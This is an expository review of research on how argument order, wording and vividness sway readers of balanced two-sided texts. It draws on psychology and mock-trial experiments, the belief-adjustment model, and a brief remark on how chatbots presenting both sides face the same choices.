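# How order, wording and vividness sway readers of balanced two-sided arguments

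## What order, framing and salience effects are

Order, framing and salience effects are differences in readers' judgments caused by how a text presents its material. An order effect comes from the sequence of the material, a framing effect from its wording, and a salience effect from how much one item stands out from those around it. Social psychologists have studied order effects since the mid-twentieth century. They have asked, for example, whether the prosecutor who speaks first or the defence lawyer who speaks last has the advantage in court, as Smith recounts in the encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects*. All these effects can arise in a two-sided text, which presents arguments for and against a position without taking a side. Even if the writer includes every serious argument and states each one accurately, readers may still lean one way because of where an argument appeared,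 how it was worded or how much it stood out.

Take the question whether assisted dying should be legal. A short two-sided answer might run:

> Supporters argue that a dying adult of sound mind should be free to choose when to die, and that doctors already hasten some deaths in private, where nobody checks what they do. Opponents argue that some patients would ask to die because they feel like a burden on their families, and that doctors cannot reliably identify these patients.

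Here is the same answer with the sides swapped:

> Opponents argue that some patients would ask to die because they feel like a burden on their families, and that doctors cannot reliably tell who these patients are. Supporters argue that a dying adult of sound mind should be free to choose the time of her death, and that doctors already hasten some deaths in private, where nobody checks what they do.

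Only the sequence has changed. Now go back to the first order and change some of the words:

> Supporters argue that a terminally ill adult of sound mind should be free to commit suicide with a doctor's help, and that doctors already end some lives in private, where nobody checks what they do. Opponents argue that concern for their families would lead some patients to ask for help to die, and that doctors cannot reliably tell which patients they are.

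Each side still makes the same two arguments, but the new wording makes the supporters' case sound harsher. It also makes the objection somewhat weaker, because acting "out of concern" for one's family sounds more like a choice than feeling like "a burden" does. Combining the two wordings with the two possible orders gives four versions of the same answer.

### Order effects and how researchers measure them

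An order effect is a difference in readers' judgments of the same material caused only by the order in which it is presented. Trueblood and Busemeyer (2012), in *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning*, define it formally as a difference between the probability people assign to a hypothesis after learning A and then B and the probability they assign after learning B and then A. It is called a primacy effect if it favours what came first and a recency effect if it favours what came last. Memory researchers use the same terms for better recall of the first or last items on a list, but here they refer only to judgment, since a reader may remember the last argument best and still side with the first.

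To measure an order effect, a researcher randomly assigns half the readers to read A then B and the other half to read B then A, then asks everyone which side they favour. The order effect is the share favouring A among those who read A first, minus the share favouring A among those who read it second. If those shares are 54% and 50%, the order effect is 4 percentage points of primacy. A negative result would mean recency.

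Readers are assigned to the two groups at random because they arrive with opinions. With enough readers, both groups start with much the same mix of opinions, so any gap afterwards comes from either the order of the arguments or chance. With 500 readers in each group, the margin of error on that 4-point gap is about 6 points either way (at the usual 95% level), so the true effect could easily be zero. With 5,000 in each group, the margin shrinks to about 2 points.

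The measure does not reflect how good each side's case is. If 70% of readers favour A in both orders, the order effect is zero. The measure also captures only net movement, so if some readers lean towards whichever side comes first and equally many lean towards whichever comes last, the two tendencies cancel. A 4-point gap does not mean that going first gains A 4 points over a neutral text, because neither group read one. If the two orders shift opinion equally in opposite directions, each shifts it by 2 points.

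Trueblood and Busemeyer describe experiments with another design, in which people read several fictitious criminal cases, with the prosecution first in a random half and the defence first in the rest. Participants judged the probability of guilt before any evidence and again after each side had presented, so the researchers could measure how the judgment changed after each side as well as where it ended.

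All of this assumes that people read to the end. If many stop after the first paragraph, the side in that paragraph will gain, but only because those people never read the other side. This is an exposure effect, a shift caused by which items a reader reads. A simple comparison of two orders can't distinguish it from primacy, so a researcher also needs some record of what people read.

### Framing, salience and vividness

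Researchers in many fields, from jury decisions to social movements, use the word "framing", but they rarely define it in the same way (Druckman, 2001). For two-sided texts, it helps to separate two senses.

Equivalency framing describes the same fact in different but logically equivalent words. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die. Each statement implies the other, so if they lead to different decisions, the wording caused the difference.

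Emphasis framing stresses one consideration over another. For example, a news report can treat an extremist group's rally as a matter of free speech or public safety. These descriptions are not equivalent, and someone who reacts differently to them may have thought of a relevant consideration she would otherwise have forgotten. This makes it much harder to call an emphasis effect a mistake.

The reworded answer on assisted dying falls somewhere between the two. "Choose the time of her death" and "commit suicide with a doctor's help" refer to the same act there, but they are not synonyms, and a person could reasonably object that one of them misdescribes it. Much of the wording in debates about values is like this, while strict equivalence is easiest to find in numbers. Researchers can measure wording effects the same way as order effects, by comparing two wordings instead of two sequences.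 If they randomly assign readers to the four combinations of order and wording, they can measure both effects at once and check whether a side's wording matters more when that side comes first.

Salience is how strongly an item draws attention compared with its surroundings. An argument can be salient because it has a heading, because it is long, or because it contains the only figure in a paragraph of generalities. Vividness is a source of salience with its own research literature. *Beyond the Obvious*, a paper on how people use information in decisions, follows the psychologists Nisbett and Ross in calling information vivid when it is concrete, provokes imagery and is emotionally rich. Suppose the opponents' half of the answer mentioned a widow of 81 who asks her doctor for help to die and then begs him not to tell her son that they discussed the care-home fees. The opponents would still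 have the same two arguments, but one of them would now be more vivid than anything on the supporters' side.

Vividness in this sense is a property of the text, separate from whether the text persuades. A researcher who identified vivid passages by how much they persuaded people would be arguing in a circle. Comparing vivid and plain passages can also mislead, because a story often adds information. If the widow is real, she is an example of what the opponents fear, and a reader who doubted that such cases occur learns that they do. A clean test of vividness keeps the information fixed and changes only how concretely the text conveys it.

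### Why order should not matter to an ideal reasoner

Suppose a reader wants to know whether the safeguards in a proposed law would protect patients who feel under pressure. She starts with even odds (1 to 1, or a probability of 50%), and the text gives her two pieces of evidence. The strength of each is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the safeguards work divided by its probability if they do not. Evidence A has a ratio of 3, so it favours the safeguards. Evidence B has a ratio of 1/3, so it counts against them equally strongly.

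If the two items are independent (meaning that, once we fix whether the safeguards work, learning one item tells us nothing more about the other), Bayes' rule takes a simple form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of A × likelihood ratio of B

| | Reads A first | Reads B first |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 1 to 1 (50%) | 1 to 1 (50%) |
| After the first item | 3 to 1 (75%) | 1 to 3 (25%) |
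| After both items | 1 to 1 (50%) | 1 to 1 (50%) |

Halfway through, the two readers should be 50 percentage points apart, as they are, because they have seen different evidence. By the end they agree, because 1 × 3 × 1/3 equals 1 × 1/3 × 3.

Assuming that the items are independent simplifies the arithmetic, but order should make no difference even without that assumption. Trueblood and Busemeyer explain that in classical probability "A and B" is the same event as "B and A", so the final probability has to be the same whichever came first. When items overlap, the reader has to adjust the second item's ratio for what she already learned from the first. Suppose A alone has a ratio of 3 and B alone a ratio of 2/3, but B's ratio drops to 5/9 for someone who already knows A, and A's drops to 5/2 for someone who already knows B. Then 3 × 5/9 and 2/3 × 5/2 both come to 5/3. A reader who ignores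 the overlap and multiplies 3 by 2/3 gets 2, which is wrong but is the same in both orders. Bad weighting produces an order effect only if an item's weight depends on its position and the changes in weight don't cancel out when the order is reversed.

The same point applies to value questions, such as whether assisted dying should be legal, even though they have no likelihood ratios. Both versions of the answer contain the same reasons, so they should lead to the same verdict if the verdict depends only on which reasons there are and how strong they are together.

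### Asch's trait lists

The classic illustration of an order effect is an experiment on impressions of character. In *Forming Impressions of Personality*, the psychologist Solomon Asch (1946) reasoned that if our impression of a person were just the sum of their traits, the same traits should always leave the same impression. He told 34 students about someone who was intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious. Another 24 students heard the same words in reverse order. Both groups then wrote a short sketch of the person and picked fitting adjectives from a checklist.

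Most students who heard "intelligent" first described an able person whose shortcomings did not overshadow his merits. Most who heard "envious" first described a "problem", someone whose difficulties got in the way of his abilities. Asch thought this effect, called primacy, arose because listeners formed an impression from the first words and interpreted later words to fit it. "Impulsive" and "critical" took on a good sense in the first list and a bad one in the second. One student explained that the intelligent man was perhaps stubborn because he knew what he was talking about and would not give in to an idea he disagreed with. On this account, a word's position matters less than how its meaning affects the interpretation of the words that follow.

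Not everyone showed this pattern. When Asch gave both orders to another 24 students, starting with the unfavourable one, 14 said their impression changed and 10 said it did not. Some of those 10 said they had waited for the whole list before forming an impression. In a companion experiment, he put one dubious trait, "evasive", at the end of a favourable list. Some listeners treated it as minor, while others said it had undone their whole impression.

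Asch's experiment illustrates an order effect but is a poor guide to how large such effects are. The samples were small, and character words are unusually open to interpretation. "Stubborn" can pass for a virtue, whereas an argument under the heading "against" is much harder to reinterpret. Sullivan (2019), in *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation*, found primacy again with similar lists in five experiments with 2,882 participants in total, but the effect was small. *There Is No Primacy Effect in Interpersonal Perception* (2020) reports none in judgments of people's actual behaviour. The replication project FORRT, in its entry *Forming impressions of personality*, also lists a failed replication, but that one tested the "primacy of warmth", which concerns how much the trait "warm" counts, regardless of its place in a list.

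### When order carries information

In the calculation for the ideal reasoner, the order carried no information, but writers often put what matters most first, and readers may know this. Suppose a reader believes that well-informed writers open with the better-supported side six times out of ten. For her, A coming first is evidence that A is the better-supported side, with a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If everything else in the text balances, she will end at 60% for A when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. The order makes a difference of 20 percentage points, even though she has made no error in reasoning. Sensitivity to order is a mistake only when the order carries no information, as when a coin toss decided it, and even then a reader who doesn't know about the coin toss isn't being unreasonable.

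The question arises for an AI because any written answer has an order and a wording. A chatbot that sets out the case for and against assisted dying has to put one side first and choose a name for the practice, even if its developers want it to favour neither side. Its readers usually can't tell whether that side came first for a reason.

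## Whether the first or the last of two opposed arguments wins

In the first well-known experiment on this question, in 1925, the psychologist Frederick Lund gave college students a document defending one side of a controversial issue and then a document defending the other. The document they read first influenced them more, whichever position it took, and Lund proposed a "law of primacy in persuasion". Researchers generally accepted this law until 1950, when Cromwell reported that the last argument had the advantage.

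In 1957 the Yale persuasion researcher Carl Hovland edited a volume of experiments called *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion*. In one chapter, he and Mandell repeated Lund's experiment and found no consistent advantage for the first side. Hovland settled on a more modest generalisation, quoted in Krugman (1965), that order matters more for people with a weak desire to understand a topic than for people with a strong one. Hovland and his co-authors also suspected that people who commit themselves after hearing only one side may then stick to it.

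After this, researchers looked less for a general winner and more for the conditions that favour the first or the last argument. The first condition they studied closely was time.

### Timing and forgetting

Norman Miller and Donald Campbell (1959) started from the fact that people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. If an argument's influence fades the same way, whether the first or the last argument wins should depend on how long before deciding people heard each side.

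Miller and Campbell used the transcript of a real trial in which someone sought damages over a defective vaporizer. The two sides alternate in a normal trial, so they edited the transcript to put everything that supported the plaintiff in one block and everything that supported the defendant in another, as LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes. Some people received the plaintiff's block first and others the defendant's. The second block followed either immediately or a week later, and people gave their judgment either immediately after the second block or a week after it.

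To see what forgetting implies here, let f(t) be the pull that a side still has on someone t weeks after she heard it. If s is the gap between the sides and d is the delay before the judgment, then at the moment of judgment the first side is s + d weeks old and the second is d weeks old. So:

advantage of the last side = f(d) − f(s + d)

This advantage grows with the time between the two sides, because the first side has had longer to fade. It shrinks with the delay before the judgment, because once both sides have faded, the difference in their age hardly matters. Forgetting alone can produce recency or no effect, but not primacy, because the first side is always at least as old as the second. To explain primacy, Miller and Campbell had to assume separately that the side people hear first keeps a small lasting advantage.

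The table shows how the two assumptions work together. The numbers for each side's pull are invented for illustration, but the last column gives Miller and Campbell's findings.

| Gap between the sides | Delay before the judgment | Pull of the first side | Pull of the second side | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 | 10 | No clear order effect |
| None | One week | 4 | 3 | Primacy |
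| One week | None | 4 | 10 | Recency |
| One week | One week | 3 | 3 | No clear order effect |

The results fitted the account well, and in 1964 Chester Insko reported further support for its predictions about timing. Wilson and Miller (1968) then tested the account with 320 students, again with intervals of one week. Delaying the judgment reduced recency, as the account predicted, but putting a week between the two arguments did not increase it.

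The two results are a bigger problem for the forgetting account than one success and one failure might suggest, because both predictions come from the same curve. If a week's delay reduces recency, an argument must lose some of its pull in the first week after people hear it. An argument heard a week ago should then be weaker than one just heard, so spacing the arguments should have made a difference. The experiment may have missed a real effect of spacing. Unless it did, the simple version of the forgetting account can't explain both results.

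If forgetting causes the order effect, people should also side with the arguments they remember best. Miller and Campbell tested people's memory of the trial as well as their opinions, and Insko did the same in his experiment, but neither study found much of a link between memory and opinion.

Forgetting over weeks also explains little about order effects in short texts. Someone who reads a two-paragraph answer about assisted dying finishes both sides within a minute or so. The gap s between the sides is therefore almost zero, and so is f(d) − f(s + d). If the last paragraph sways her more, something other than this forgetting must be the cause.

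### Careful readers, and readers who look for a signal

One possible factor is how much readers think about the arguments. In *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994) ran two experiments in which people received two opposing messages. They varied the order of the messages and how much the topic concerned the reader personally, since people tend to think harder about things that affect them. The first message had more influence on the final judgment when the situation encouraged a lot of thought about the messages, while the second had more influence when it encouraged little.

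Their explanation is based on the strength of attitudes. Someone who thinks hard about the first message forms a firm opinion that is hard for the second message to change, while someone who skims the first message forms only a weak opinion that the second can easily replace.

Hovland thought that order mattered less for people who wanted to understand, but Haugtvedt and Wegener found primacy among careful readers and recency among casual ones. A null result may therefore occur because the two effects cancel out.

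*Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) describes a 1990 mock-trial experiment by Kassin, Reddy and colleagues whose results are consistent with this. Participants watched an ambiguous piece of evidence, which either the prosecution or the defence explained to them beforehand or afterwards. Participants who scored high in "need for cognition", roughly a taste for effortful thinking, were more influenced by explanations that came before the evidence, while those who scored low were more influenced by explanations that came after.

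Readers may also take the order as a sign of which side is better supported. In three studies reported in *Inferring the importance of arguments* (2003), Igou and Bless found that people expect the most important arguments to appear in a particular place, and that arguments have the most influence there. When the researchers made those expectations less applicable, the order effects disappeared.

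The disappearance suggests that order effects don't come only from fading memory or flagging attention, because then it wouldn't matter what readers thought the order meant. It also makes the direction of the effect hard to predict without knowing what readers expect of a particular kind of text. Someone reading a news report on assisted dying might expect the most important point first. Someone reading an essay that says "supporters say this, but opponents say that" might take the second half as the writer's own view. The same two arguments in the same order could then produce primacy in the news report and recency in the essay.

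### Mock trials

Lawyers have a practical interest in this question because procedural rules fix who speaks when. In US federal criminal trials, the prosecution gives its closing argument first, the defence replies, and the prosecution then gets a rebuttal. In Germany, the defendant has the last word. The American order favours the prosecution if the last argument tends to win, but the last word may not be worth much if the first argument does.

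In 1968 the legal scholar Lawson concluded that one could predict "with a reasonably high degree of confidence" that primacy effects, which favor the first argument, influence jurors, as quoted in Stetson University's *Order as a Form of Persuasion*. Most later experiments have contradicted his conclusion.

The most detailed test is *Coherence-Based Reasoning and Order Effects in Legal Judgments* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2020). Participants, most of them in their twenties, acted as jurors in the case of Hans, whose company accused him of stealing money from its safe. There were twelve pieces of evidence. For example, few people knew the access code, and an eyewitness was confident of having seen Hans at the scene, but someone else had seen him shortly afterwards somewhere hard to reach so quickly. Participants saw each piece once, on a screen, then gave a verdict and estimated the probability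 that Hans was guilty.

The first study, with 221 participants, compared two orders: all the incriminating evidence followed by the exculpating evidence, and the two kinds mixed. According to the passage that Stetson University quotes, 32% of participants convicted when the incriminating evidence came first and 40% when the evidence was mixed, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Participants' estimates of the probability of guilt were also about 10 percentage points lower when the incriminating evidence came first, and that difference was statistically significant.

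The second study, with 332 participants, added a third order, in which the exculpating evidence came first. In both studies the researchers also asked about half the participants which way they were leaning after half of the evidence. The conviction rates in the second study, worked out from the regression that Engel and colleagues report, were as follows:

| Order of the evidence | Convicted, not asked for an early view | Convicted, asked for an early view |
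|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first, exculpating later | 28% | 33% |
| Mixed | 41% | 45% |
| Exculpating first, incriminating later | 55% | 58% |

Averaged over the two columns, convictions were about 26 percentage points lower when the incriminating evidence came first than when it came last. With roughly 90 and 120 people in the two groups, the margin of error is about 13 points either way. The true effect could therefore be anywhere from about 13 to 39 points, and any effect in that range would be a recency effect, meaning that evidence had more influence when it came last.

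Engel and colleagues had expected that asking jurors for their view halfway through would push the results towards primacy. They relied on a theory of "coherence", which holds that people make sense of conflicting evidence by building a consistent story. Once a story starts to form, evidence that fits it seems stronger and conflicting evidence seems weaker, so jurors who had stated a view should have clung to it. But the recency effect was about the same size whether or not jurors had answered the question.

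Of the jurors who did answer halfway through, 61% of those who had seen only incriminating evidence leaned towards guilty, against 12% of those who had seen only exculpating evidence. That gap was reasonable, but it reversed once everyone had seen all the evidence. Jurors who had started with the incriminating evidence then put the probability of guilt at 53% on average, compared with 64% for those who had started with the exculpating evidence. Engel and colleagues describe this as jurors correcting for the bias in their early view. It looks more like overcorrection, since a correction of the right size would have brought the two groups together.

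The theory of coherence was partly right. Before the case, participants rated how strong each type of evidence was in unrelated everyday stories, and they rated it again after the verdict. Their ratings moved towards whichever verdict they chose, by 4% of the scale in the first study and 5% in the second. So participants did adjust their view of the evidence to fit their verdict. But the ratings moved by about the same amount in every order, so this doesn't explain why the order changed which verdict they reached.

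Findings from students may not apply to judges. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, gave summaries of six real Polish criminal cases to 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people with no legal background. Each summary had an incriminating part and an exonerating part, and participants rated guilt from 1 to 10 after reading both. For half the cases, they also rated guilt after the first part.

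All four groups showed recency. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, guilt ratings were higher when the incriminating part came last, by 0.21 among laypeople, 0.14 among judges, 0.12 among prosecutors and 0.08 among attorneys. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.073), and there were few prosecutors and attorneys. The professionals also came from the first author's network and filled in the booklets at home, where nobody could check that they read the two parts in order. A smaller follow-up, in which an experimenter supervised psychology students, found recency again. The results give no reason to think that judges are immune to recency, but they don't establish whether judges and other lawyers are less susceptible than laypeople.

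Some recency effects are smaller. In an experiment by McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), which Wojciechowski and colleagues review, people rated their confidence in guilt after a strong prosecution case and a weak defence. The average was 0.72 when the prosecution came first and 0.75 when it came last, so the order made little practical difference.

### A null result with law students

Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, found no order effect. They gave 475 German law students a realistic file on a manslaughter case and asked them to choose a prison sentence. The file included both sides' closing arguments, each demanding a particular sentence. The researchers varied the demands and their order. They had publicly recorded their predictions before analysing the data.

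When the prosecution asked for 153 months and the defence for 75, the average sentence was 102.9 months with the prosecution first and 102.6 months with the defence first. The other two pairs of demands gave similarly small differences. Across all three pairs, sentences were about 0.2 months longer when the prosecution went first, with a margin of error of roughly 4.5 months either way, so the experiment rules out large effects but not small ones.

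The demands did affect the students' sentences. When the average of the two demands rose from 90 to 114 months, the average sentence rose by about 16 months. The sentences were also more spread out when the demands were far apart. Imhoff and Nickolaus think that some students followed the high number and others the low one, regardless of which came first.

Two differences could explain why order mattered for Hans and not here. Imhoff and Nickolaus varied the order of two demands but left the case file, which held most of what the students needed for their decision, unchanged. Their students could also turn back to an earlier page, which Engel's participants could not. Imhoff and Nickolaus defend this choice by saying that real judges take notes and have both demands in front of them when they decide, but they accept that it may have weakened an order effect that would otherwise have appeared.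 We can't tell from the two experiments which difference mattered, because both changed at once.

The ability to turn back seems especially relevant for written two-sided texts. A reader with two short paragraphs on one screen can reread either whenever she likes. If she does, she is closer to the law students than to Engel's jurors.

### Strong evidence first, or strong evidence last

Some researchers have used mock trials to study a slightly different question, whether the strongest evidence should come early or late. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, responded to Thibaut and Walker's claim that recency was pervasive in criminal trials. In 1972, Thibaut, Walker and their colleagues had varied which side came first and whether each side built from weak arguments to strong ones or the reverse. They found significant recency in three of the four conditions.

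Pennington argued that earlier experiments had left out too much of what happens in a courtroom, so he kept the structure of a criminal trial and changed the order of witnesses and testimony. This time he found primacy, as mock jurors returned guilty verdicts most often when the witnesses who most strongly suggested guilt came first and gave their most damaging testimony first.

*The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts* (2021) reports the opposite result on much the same question, so the earlier finding is no longer such a good reason to distrust recency in simplified trials. In its first two studies, participants read about a homicide trial with two strong and two weak pieces of evidence, presented in different orders. They returned more guilty verdicts when the last piece was strong than when it was weak.

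In the first study, the fingerprint evidence was strong and the DNA evidence was weak, and in the second this was reversed. Recency appeared both times, so the result can't come merely from jurors being more impressed by one type of evidence. A third study, with another trial and six pieces of evidence, tested specifically for primacy and again found only recency.

The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. Pennington suggested that the length and type of the case might matter. Jurors have more time to settle into a view during a long trial than when they read four pieces of evidence on a page. But we can't tell from these experiments whether length explains the difference, because Pennington's trial also differed from the newer ones in several other ways.

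### When the second side can answer the first

In most of these experiments, each side's material stays the same in both orders, but in a real argument whoever speaks second can respond to what the other side said. This advantage has nothing to do with memory or attention, and it is one reason lawyers value the last word.

According to the review by Engel and colleagues, mock jurors in a 1962 experiment by Insko read a statement from each side. Some statements gave only their own side's case, while others also discussed and dismissed the evidence against it. A statement that dealt with the contrary evidence had the advantage over one that ignored it when it came second. It also had the advantage when it came first and jurors knew from the start that the facts were in dispute.

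The same thing can happen in a text that is meant to be balanced. Suppose a writer sets out the case for assisted dying and then writes that opponents "reply that" doctors cannot reliably identify patients under pressure. The opponents are answering the supporters, who get no chance to answer back. If readers then lean towards the opponents, swapping the paragraphs may not isolate the effect of order, because the writer will probably have to rewrite the reply too. A test can measure the effect of order alone only if each half makes sense without the other.

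### What predicts the direction

An argument's position does not by itself predict whether it will win. In *Differential Effects of Complementary and Competing Variables in Primacy-Recency*, Rosnow, Holz and Levin (1966) observed that attempts to fit the relevant factors into one theory had not fully succeeded. A year later, Rosnow and Robinson described the field's findings as "an assortment of miscellaneous variables" (quoted by Imhoff and Nickolaus), some of which tended to favor the first argument (primacy) and others the last (recency).

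The most relevant attempt to combine the evidence since then is Whitesmith's meta-analysis, in the chapter *Predicting Serial Position Effects*. She was interested in intelligence analysts, who often receive conflicting reports one after another, but she found no compelling evidence that order affects them differently from other people. She concluded that order effects probably depend on the amount and type of information people receive, whether they have to rely on memory, and whether they are accountable for their judgment. Her results also undermine key assumptions of the leading models, including the belief-adjustment model, which is meant to predict the direction of the effect partly from whether people update their beliefs after each item or only at the end.

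Reliance on memory best fits the contrast between the law students and Engel's jurors. Researchers could easily test this directly by giving all participants the same evidence in one of two orders and letting only half of the participants look back at it.

Other plausible predictors have done less well. Careful thought favoured the first message in Haugtvedt and Wegener's experiments, yet judges reading summaries of real cases gave more weight to whatever came last. The judges may have rushed through their booklets, but if we explain away every unwelcome result like this, the theory no longer predicts anything. Whether people are asked for an opinion partway through doesn't reliably predict the winner either. In the experiments Engel and colleagues review, Kerstholt and Jackson (1998) asked mock jurors to judge guilt after each piece of evidence and found recency, while Stone (1969) asked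 for a tentative verdict after each side and found primacy.

Judging from the mock trials, the last argument is somewhat more likely to win than the first when readers form an opinion as soon as they finish a short text. I would not put much weight on the larger estimates, though, because participants in those studies received the evidence in one-sided blocks, and those in Engel's study could see it only once.

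## A question asked between the two sides: the homeopathy experiments

Experimenters often stop people halfway through a two-sided text to ask what they think. Three recent experiments on homeopathy suggest that this interruption can determine whether the order of the sides matters.

Homeopaths treat illness with extremely diluted substances, and the scientific consensus is that these remedies don't work. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026), published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, reports experiments with 1,124 participants in total. The researchers tested how people who believe in homeopathy respond when they learn about both the consensus and a few isolated findings that support their belief. One text gave the isolated findings and the other gave the consensus, and the researchers varied which came first.

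In the first two experiments, participants read one text, answered a question about trust, and then read the other text. The order of the texts made a difference. In the third experiment, the researchers removed the question and found no order effect.

The researchers' explanation is that someone who has just said how much she trusts what she read will try to keep her later answers consistent with that. This could help either text. A supporter who says she trusts the favourable findings might defend them when she reads about the consensus. But she might also feel that she can hardly dismiss scientists now, having just trusted them when they agreed with her, which would help the last text.

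The two sides were not equal in weight, since one text reported single studies and the other reported what scientists conclude from the research as a whole. A careful reader should end up close to the consensus in either order. Only the consensus text partly counters the other when it comes second, because scientists who judge that homeopathy doesn't work have presumably taken the odd favourable study into account. Two equally strong arguments might therefore not produce an order effect of the same size.

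The comparison also has a weakness. If an effect appears in two experiments and not in a third, the missing question may be the reason, but so may chance or a difference between the groups of participants. The question would be a more convincing explanation if other research gave reason to expect it to matter. The best-known theory of order effects does, though the reason is unrelated to consistency.

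### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, published in 1992, distinguishes two ways of reaching a judgment. In step-by-step judgment, people update their opinion after each piece of evidence. In end-of-sequence judgment, they form an opinion only after taking in all the evidence.

The central assumption is that a negative argument lowers a belief in proportion to how strong the belief already is, while a positive argument raises it in proportion to how far it is from certainty. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call this a contrast or surprise effect.

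Let p be the current belief on a scale from 0 to 1, and let e be the strength of an argument, also from 0 to 1. In a simple version of the model:

after an argument for: new belief = p + e × (1 − p)

after an argument against: new belief = p − e × p

An argument of strength 0.4 for the claim moves a reader's belief 40% of the way from its current value to 1. An equally strong argument against the claim moves the belief 40% of the way to 0. Suppose a reader starts at 0.5 because she has no view on whether the safeguards in an assisted dying law would work, and then reads two equally strong arguments.

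| | For, then against | Against, then for |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After the first argument | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| After the second argument | 0.42 | 0.58 |

In the first column, the reader's belief starts with 0.5 of room above it, and the argument for the safeguards raises it by 0.20. The belief then has 0.7 of room below it, and the argument against them lowers it by 0.28. In the second column, the order and the changes are reversed. Each reader ends up on the side of the argument she read last, so the model predicts recency.

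An ideal reasoner would end at 0.5 whichever argument came first. In the belief-adjustment model, the second argument moves the reader past 0.5 because its effect depends on what she believed after the first.

We can also work out how large the order effect should be. If the argument for has strength a and the argument against has strength b, the two final beliefs are:

for, then against: (1 − b) × (p + a × (1 − p))

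against, then for: (1 − b) × p + a × (1 − (1 − b) × p)

Subtracting the first from the second leaves a × b. In the table that is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, the gap between 0.42 and 0.58. The starting belief p drops out, so a convinced reader should show the same gap as an undecided one. Someone who starts at 0.9 ends at about 0.56 in one order and 0.72 in the other. The gap also shrinks when one side is weak. If one argument has a strength of 0.4 and the other only 0.1, the order changes the final belief by just 0.04.

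Two arguments on the same side should produce no order effect, because each closes a fixed share of the remaining distance and the total is the same in either order. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports a test of these predictions. Participants showed recency when the evidence conflicted, and the effect was larger when the conflicting items differed more in how favourable they seemed. It persisted after training intended to help participants understand the task.

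In end-of-sequence judgment, if our reader first weighed the two arguments against each other and then adjusted her belief once, they would cancel out and she would stay at 0.5. Hogarth and Einhorn didn't think people would always manage this. They predicted primacy when people give a single judgment at the end of a short, simple task. If the task is complex, they predicted recency even with a single final judgment, because holding all the evidence in mind is hard and people would fall back on updating step by step.

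On this account, a question between the two sides could affect readers even if they don't care about being consistent, because it makes them settle on a belief after the first side, which the second side can then change.

### One question between the sides, or one after every piece

Qiao and Lagnado tested this in 2025 in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*. Their 159 participants read about a criminal case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor wrongly convicted of murdering her two baby sons. Participants saw four pieces of prosecution evidence followed by four pieces of defence evidence, or the reverse. One group gave a verdict and a probability of guilt after every piece, while the other did so only after each side.

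Among people who judged every piece of evidence, the average final probability of guilt was 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when it came first. This recency effect of 19 percentage points also appeared in the verdicts. People who judged only after each side showed no significant order effect on either measure.

This second result is a problem for the belief-adjustment model. Qiao and Lagnado point out that eight pieces of evidence in an unfamiliar case count as a complex task by Hogarth and Einhorn's definition, so the model predicts recency however people respond. They also note that people who judge after each side might treat each side as one large item. That would be step-by-step judgment with two steps, for which the model also predicts recency.

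The homeopathy experiments also give reason to doubt that any interruption is enough to make order matter. Participants in the group with no order effect had to answer more questions between the two sides than the homeopathy participants did. Engel's study gives another reason for doubt, since the recency effect was about the same size whether or not mock jurors were asked for an early leaning.

One possible explanation is that the homeopathy participants already held a firm view and the mock jurors did not. Supporters of homeopathy have a belief to defend when a researcher asks what they trust, and their answer may commit them to more than a guess about a stranger's guilt would. Another is that the two homeopathy texts were unequal in weight. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

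Qiao and Lagnado ran a second study to test whether it matters which side people judge piece by piece. The 93 participants judged each piece of evidence from the first side separately, then the whole second side at once. On average, they put the probability of guilt at 60.7% when the prosecution came last and 55.4% when it came first. The difference of about 5 points was not statistically significant, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency appears only when people process the last side step by step. That fits both of their studies, but the second could easily have missed a moderate recency effect.

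They also checked whether people updated their beliefs consistently with their own judgments of the evidence. At each stage, participants said how likely the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and how likely if she were innocent. Bayes' rule combines these answers with a participant's previous estimate of guilt to give the estimate they should reach next. When people judged the evidence piece by piece, their estimates were generally close to these predictions. When they judged the second side all at once, they moved further towards it than their own answers justified. In the second study, for example, people who saw the prosecution first should have ended at a 70% chance of guilt but ended at 55%.

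So the order effect appeared in the people whose individual steps looked most rational. Both can be true because participants may have rated a piece of evidence as stronger or weaker depending on what they had already seen. Someone can then apply Bayes' rule correctly to her own ratings at every step and still reach a different conclusion from someone who saw the same evidence in reverse order.

### What answering does to the first argument

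Some research suggests that answering a question about an argument reduces the argument's influence afterwards. This runs against the common-sense worry that people who are asked for an early opinion will stick to it. Hovland and his co-authors had this worry in the 1950s, and the consistency explanation belongs to the same tradition.

*Dwelling on the bad* (Burns, Pothos and White, 2025) reviews several experiments of this kind. In one, by Burns and Hohnemann, 299 people read pairs of arguments, one for a change in behaviour and one against it. They then rated how likely an average American would be to make the change. Some people also gave a rating after the first argument, and for them that argument had less influence on the final rating. For instance, when the negative argument came first, people who gave a rating after it had more positive final ratings than people who gave only a final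 rating.

White and colleagues found the same thing in experiments where people had to ignore the first item and judge only the second. The first item still affected them, but less so if they had rated it. Giving an answer seemed to let people put the first item aside.

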